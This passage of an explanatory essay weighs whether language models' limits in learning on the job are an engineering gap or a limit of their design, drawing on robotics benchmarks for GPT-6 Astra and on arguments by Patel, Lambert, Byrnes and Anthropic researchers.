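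TasteVal gives more direct evidence on prediction, in a different kind of work. Models' forecasts of AI experiments show that they do predict consequences in a field they know well, though with plenty of room to improve.

### Models trained on video

If text teaches a model too little about the physical world, a model trained on video should control robots better. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune, says that OpenAI's researchers expected this at the start of 2026. They thought video models like Sora were the best route to robots because generating realistic video requires some understanding of physics. By November they had changed their minds because general models such as GPT-6 Astra worked on robots directly, and OpenAI folded its robotics team into the rest of the company. OpenAI was also cutting costs and had dropped Sora, so the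 decision wasn't purely scientific.

RoboLab-120, a simulated test of handling objects, shows the reason for the change. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives figures from researchers at Nvidia, who ran Astra as an agent in a continuous coding session and, separately, had it choose each movement directly. They also ran π0.5, a specialised robot model, and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, from Nvidia's Cosmos family of video-trained world models.

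| System | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra as an agent | 74.8% | $36.40 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 66.3% | $1.96 | 18.56 seconds |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | – | Milliseconds |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | – | Milliseconds |

The best specialised model on the test's public ranking scored 51.0%. Astra had no extra training on robot data, so these are striking results for a model that learned mostly from text and still images. They don't show that training on text works better than training on video, because the systems differ in almost every other way. The Cosmos model is small and built to answer in milliseconds, while Astra used 30.9 million tokens for each task it completed as an agent. A robot that needs 18 seconds of processing before each movement is too slow for tasks such as catching a falling cup.

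The two kinds of system also fail at different things. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* discusses RoboDojo, another simulated test, which has 42 tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Astra briefly led the ranking, but a few more precision tasks would have put another model on top.

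Unlike either of those tests, a 2025 comparison by Meta, made before LeCun left, pitted his design against a video generator. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which uses LeCun's design, took about 16 seconds to choose a movement by predicting the results of many possible actions in its abstract representation. Planning with a Cosmos model that generated video took about four minutes and worked less well. This supports the claim that predicting every detail is wasteful, but it doesn't show whether a JEPA would do better than a large language model. Nobody has shown that either kind of video model helps with office work.

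Some researchers expect robots to combine language models with small specialised models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that robots will still need the specialised models on board, because language models are slow and depend on a connection to a distant server. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that others think one large model could eventually do the work of both, and notes that Astra can already specify exact gripper positions instead of leaving them to a lower-level model.

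### Knowing how things work but not how they stand

A rival diagnosis is that language models understand well enough how software and offices generally work, but fail because they don't know the current state of a particular codebase or office. The blogger nathom makes this argument in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*. Suppose Anthropic collected successful programming sessions every month and trained its next model on them. The new model would know more about how programming goes, but it still wouldn't know what had happened in a customer's project yesterday. According to nathom, a model's world state (its knowledge of the current situation) exists only in its KV cache, and better training of the usual kind improves only its world model (its knowledge of how things generally work).

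The distinction is useful, but it only roughly matches the division between weights and cache. Weights contain a good deal of world state, though all of it is old. A model trained in spring, for example, contains information about who led each country at that time. Developers can add newer state by further training, as the experiments with recent disasters showed. An agent can also keep the current state in files or look it up when needed.

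A robot experiment illustrates what a model can do when it is given the state of its surroundings. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a real Unitree G1 robot. They gave it a lasting memory of where the robot had seen objects, and a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen the system had never seen, it put the coffee bags in the middle of the island and threw away cartons that had gone bad. When someone asked for their medicine, which was out of view, it used stored images to find it.

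Nobody trained the system on that kitchen. The model already had general knowledge of kitchens and of what people do with spoiled milk, and the memory supplied the locations of things in this one. Two demonstrations can't show how often the system succeeds, and ready-made skills handled the grasping that the models failed at in the simulated test. Still, the result fits the evidence from ARC-AGI-3, where models with unchanged weights did far better once the harness stopped discarding their reasoning, and from *WorkWorlds*, where agents that had found the evidence did equally well with few files or hundreds.

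CL-bench suggests the opposite, because models failed most of its tasks even when given every relevant fact. They did especially badly at working out laws from data, which is part of building a world model of an unfamiliar system.

### One failure, two explanations

The lock that the billing agent first tried as a repair shows how to tell the two diagnoses apart. It was supposed to limit each customer to one payment reminder, but each of the company's two servers keeps its own lock in memory, so the customer gets one reminder per server.

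Suppose someone asks the agent, before it makes the change, how many reminders a customer will get. It says one, which is wrong. If it lacks the world state, it understands locks perfectly well but assumes that there is only one server. If it lacks the world model, it thinks a lock in one server's memory will stop every other server too. Further questions separate the two:

| What the agent is told | Answer if it lacked only the state | Answer if it lacks the model | What would happen |
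|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the servers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| There are two servers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Suppose there were three | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Most benchmarks test only the case in the top row, where the agent fails and either diagnosis would explain the failure. Telling the agent about the servers distinguishes the two diagnoses, because that information can help only if the agent understands what follows from it.

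Another question tests whether the agent has only memorized that two servers send two reminders: how many does the customer get if both servers use a single lock in a shared database? The correct answer is one. An agent with a patchwork of rules might still answer two, just as the Manhattan models made errors when a detour took them off the routes they had learned.

The two faults need different fixes. An agent that lacks the state needs to open the settings file that lists the servers, which takes almost no effort. Reading that file wouldn't help an agent that lacks the model. That agent needs either training or an experiment, and experiments are easy in software. For example, it can run the job on two test servers and count the reminders.

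Merging accounts is harder to try out, because once a customer has seen confidential invoices, the disclosure can't be undone. The agent has to predict the damage from what it knows. A strong current model, told that two subsidiaries are suing each other, would almost certainly warn against putting their invoices in one account. The agent's mistake in the billing case therefore came from a missing piece of world state. But in the fragile dish case, most of the models broke the dish even though the researchers had told them the fact that mattered.

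## Engineering gap or limit of the design

A new engineer would make both kinds of mistake in the first month, and fewer of them by the sixth. The best-known argument that language models can't improve in this way comes from Patel's June 2025 essay and has three premises:

- People are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise.
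- A user can teach a model only by writing instructions, and instructions don't produce this kind of improvement.
- Whatever a model picks up during a session disappears at the end, and a summary keeps too little of it.

Patel concludes that a model can do many of a job's tasks but can't hold the job. He estimates that if AI progress had stopped that June, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that white-collar jobs would be automated within five years even without further progress.

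The evidence comes from work on Patel's podcast. After more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, Patel rates the models five out of ten. When Patel and a model write an essay together, the model's first few suggestions are bad, but after Patel rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result, its next suggestion is often good. By the following session, the model has lost what it learned about Patel's style.

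To support the second premise, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never played. No student would learn to play from those notes, however good they became. The comparison suits skills that need practice but is less convincing for editing. Every copy of a model can already edit, so it only has to learn a particular customer's taste, and the next session could start with fifty paragraphs Patel has rewritten as examples.

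In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could do the same, using feedback from colleagues and the model's own judgement. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each adjustment, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree.

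A difference of degree can still be very large. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations of computation and expects training runs to use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If a method learned as efficiently as the best people and needed no more computation than a brain, running it on existing chips could produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it matches people at learning on the job.

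Patel gives even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as a person does. A video editor, for example, learns over six months what works for a channel. A good test of Patel's argument is whether an agent with frozen weights could learn this way using only notes and examples. If it could, the second premise would be false.

### What the laboratories' spending shows

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument based on what AI companies buy. It describes a whole industry that builds practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that artificial general intelligence isn't close if they won't. Patel takes the spending as a sign that the laboratories expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

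But the training could be worth paying for even if a general learner were close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teaching a model to use spreadsheets costs $50 million and brings in $10 million a month. The training would pay for itself in five months, so a laboratory that expected a general learner in two years would still do it. Teaching a common skill once may also be cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately.

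Patel accepts the second point for common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. A biologist told Patel about deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a training programme for each of the hundred small judgements a worker makes in a day.

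This part of the essay is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on what the laboratories believe. The inference from their spending would fail if a laboratory had a model that could learn on the job and kept buying spreadsheet training anyway.

Some people expect laboratories to build an automated AI researcher first and have it work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. One reader replied that the system would only need to speed up ordinary research, so that five to fifteen years of progress took one to three. Later evidence partly supports the reader. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments about twice as efficiently as human experts while its weights stayed fixed. But people had chosen the problems, and none was to invent a new way of learning.

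### How Patel's view changed

By June 2026, Patel was taking the opposing case more seriously in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say that new staff aren't worth their pay for the first six months. If a context window could hold six months of experience on the job, the model might not need to change its weights.

Patel's reply is that a cache can't keep growing with every month and every user. In Llama 3 70B, an older model, each token in the context window takes up 320 KB. The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, were the product of 15 trillion training tokens, which works out at

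70 × 10⁹ × 16 / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

A token in the context window therefore takes up about 35 million times as much memory as a training token does in the weights. But DeepSeek's much smaller cache reduces the ratio to about 95,000, and with that cache six months of text would easily fit on one chip.

A second part of the reply is more convincing. People get good at a job by compressing what happened into a few lessons, not by remembering every day word for word, and Patel thinks the compression itself helps them generalise. Transcripts in a context window haven't been compressed in this way.

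Patel also thinks more practice environments won't be enough, because much important work can't be repeated. A model can attempt the same programming problem a thousand times in parallel, but a lawyer can't rerun a trial to see which argument won it. For such work, a model has to learn from a small amount of real experience.

In 2025, Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models, but a year later doubted that architecture was the main bottleneck and listed several ideas that ought to work. One is self-distillation at the end of each week's work that the user approves. A more speculative one is for the model to build a simulation of a customer's work and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, plays out dozens of imagined steps for every real one. That is why it would probably beat a novice after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours,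 though an office is much harder to simulate.

These changes bring Patel close to the view that the limit is an engineering problem. Patel still thinks the weights have to change, but now thinks this might happen by the end of 2027 with methods researchers already have or can foresee.

### Learning, but not as people do

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejects the comparison with people. He says the industry is trying to get from the Wright brothers' aircraft to a Boeing 737 as fast as possible, and is no longer trying to build a bird. He expects language model systems to learn continually, but not in the way people do. He argues that models already pick up subtle context quickly, and that better models with more context and better memory should produce results that look the same as human learning.

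The argument depends on two premises. The first is that an employer cares about results and not how the system gets them, which is hard to dispute. The second is that scaling the present design will deliver those results, and the evidence for this is mixed. Asawa and colleagues found that models learned more from a plain record of earlier tasks than from special memory systems, which suggests that a capable model with enough context needs little else. But ImprintBench found systematic failures in retrieval as well as training.

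Lambert also predicted that models released over the following 18 months would make ChatGPT's memory start to seem "magical". That period is ending about now. Current agents do far better in unfamiliar games when they can keep their earlier reasoning, but in other tests they have acted on outdated notes, so the prediction looks at best partly right.

Lambert's view implies that each stronger model should make better use of the same six months of records. If each new model did better on fresh tasks but still did no better on its hundredth task for a customer than on its tenth, scaling wouldn't be producing the learning Lambert expects from it.

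The blogger Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes alongside Lambert, thinks models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually. That could be true whether the limit comes from engineering or the design.

### Whether a frozen network can imitate a learner

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the most detailed case that the limit is in the design. His example of a real learner is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which started with random weights, changed them over millions of games against itself, and found strategies that nobody had shown it. By this standard, longer context windows and better notes help a model keep track of information but don't let it build new knowledge. Similarly, no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a leading expert.

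Byrnes imagines a network that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, changing its weights as it goes. Developers then train a transformer on the record of those steps as they would a language model, by having it predict each next move, and freeze its weights. Byrnes asks whether the frozen transformer would keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies beyond anything in the record.

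Given a record of another system learning, an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would settle on the one that produced the record, including its rule for learning. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the computations that one transformer can carry out with fixed weights, and finds the closest imitation there. To keep improving as the other system does, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce, in the temporary numbers it computes while running, the effect of millions of weight changes in that system's network. Byrnes accepts that it might imitate a few such changes. But later changes build on earlier ones, so the only practical way to get the result of millions of steps is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running a learning algorithm of its own.

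Byrnes thinks the same applies to reinforcement learning, which also ends with a frozen network. The argument doesn't settle whether systems whose weights change could learn this way, though Byrnes doubts that language models could keep inventing useful concepts and training themselves on them.

It also provides little evidence about ordinary office work. Byrnes thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by recombining what they already knew, without learning anything new. Learning about the lawsuit would not require the billing agent to invent a field of science.

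### What writing things down can do

One reader argued that the obstacle is the transformer rather than imitation. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a transformer with 80 layers can carry out about 80 steps of learning in sequence before it produces a token, however long its context window. A network that fed its final results back into its first layer wouldn't have this limit. If the reader is right, a different design could remove the limit.

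A transformer can send information from its top layer back to its bottom layer only through the text it writes. A model with 80 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out up to 800,000 steps in sequence, but only the chosen tokens return to the bottom layer. At 17 bits each, the 10,000 tokens carry about 21 kilobytes.

Byrnes doubts that this is enough. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and the model would have to build up that understanding from nothing each time it produced a token. Its own notes wouldn't help, because it would have to process them in the same way as the textbooks. A student would need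 weeks to learn the material, but the student's brain changes along the way, so a page that made no sense in the first week is readable in the fourth.

Another reader replied that the model could learn to write explanations suited to itself. For example, if it worked out that a matrix can be seen as a transformation of space and wrote this down well, its early layers could take in the idea quickly and its cache would keep a rich version for later tokens to use. Reinforcement learning would reward models that did this. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations. Both expected the models of the time to fail the test.

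The closest existing evidence is mixed. Models from 2025 did badly on CL-bench's new mathematical systems, as Byrnes would expect. But GPT-6 Astra, with frozen weights, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and planned with them. Those games have few rules compared with linear algebra. A frozen model that passed the linear algebra test would refute Byrnes's claim that understanding has to be in the weights.

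A less demanding test would be to stop recording the Breakout player long before it reached its best and see whether the imitator went on to overtake it. Several papers claim to have trained imitators that learn, but Byrnes thinks they confuse learning to play with learning to learn. One reader offered a chart from such a paper as a counterexample, then conceded having misread it after working through it with Byrnes.

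A third reader built a small network that imitated a method for choosing among slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 plays and kept learning up to the hundredth play, which is a counterexample to the broadest form of the claim. But the method only needs a count and an average for each machine. Byrnes's argument is about learning in which each step depends on understanding the one before, which this task doesn't test.

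### Where the model ends

Part of the dispute is about what counts as the learner. Let θ stand for the weights and *m* for everything the system has stored outside them, such as notes, files and logs. The system answers a question *x* and then updates its store:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *m*; θ),  *m* ← *g*(*m*, *x*, *y*; θ).

The weights θ never change after release, so if "the model" means only θ, it can't learn after that point, and no experiment could show otherwise. If the learner is θ and *m* together, an experiment can test whether it learns by checking whether its work improves as *m* grows.

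Lambert's claim is about the whole system, while Byrnes's is about what a network can do with θ fixed. Both could be right if most jobs need little of what Byrnes calls real learning. Patel's 2025 complaint, like Lambert's claim, was about the whole system, since Patel wanted a better editor and didn't mind where the improvement was stored.

What notes can achieve doesn't depend on how we define continual learning. Byrnes doesn't mind people calling a database of facts continual learning, but compares it to giving someone from 30,000 BC a library of modern textbooks and asking for a cheaper laser sensor. That person would need years of study before the library became useful.

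The two parts also can't be judged separately, because a note's usefulness depends on the weights of the model that uses it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes giving models an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. A company that moved its agent's notes from one model to another might therefore lose some of what the agent had learned, even if every file arrived intact.

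The boundary could also be widened to treat a whole series of models as the learner, as one of Byrnes's readers suggested. ChatGPT, for example, has changed over the years in response to complaints and failures, though each version was frozen. This is learning of a kind, but it takes months, the developers do much of it, and the next version won't learn from it why one billing team keeps two accounts apart.

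Richard Sutton would draw the boundary more strictly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls the phrase "continual learning" redundant because acting and learning normally happen together. On that view, it is odd for a system to stop learning when people start to use it.

### Two forecasts from Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. He called it another of those problems, presumably referring to earlier obstacles that had looked fundamental but were later overcome. He gave no date and didn't describe the evidence, so his claim is hard to check.

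When Patel later asked why models get worse on long inputs, Amodei said this can happen when a developer trains a model on short inputs and then serves it with long ones. That would make the decline an engineering problem, and Byrnes understands Amodei to think that longer context might be enough by itself. Amodei's explanation would look wrong if models trained extensively on million-token inputs still used them much less well than short ones.

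Research partly supports Amodei's original remark. Small models learned new facts through self-distillation and sparse updates with much less forgetting than through ordinary fine-tuning, and neither method needed a new theory of learning. But no method in the July 2026 comparison worked for every kind of change.

Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, made a bolder forecast. He said on the podcast No Priors that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Other researchers were more cautious. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of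 OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away.

With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast looks wrong if it meant learning in the weights. In June, Patel could name only narrow products that learned from their users. One was Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits and learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but learns only which suggestions people accept. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram still described getting new contexts into the weights as the bottleneck. No leading laboratory appears to have released a general model that learns each customer's job in its weights. The methods OpenAI and Anthropic have published for preserving an agent's experience mostly use saved reasoning, summaries and logs, which do not change the weights.

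Douglas has a better case if notes and files count. Agents now carry useful information from one session to the next, and strong models keep working well after several summaries. But agents may follow a note after it has stopped being true, which makes "satisfying" a hard standard to meet. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which expects notes to be the main route, predicted only that they would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and that forecast is holding up better.
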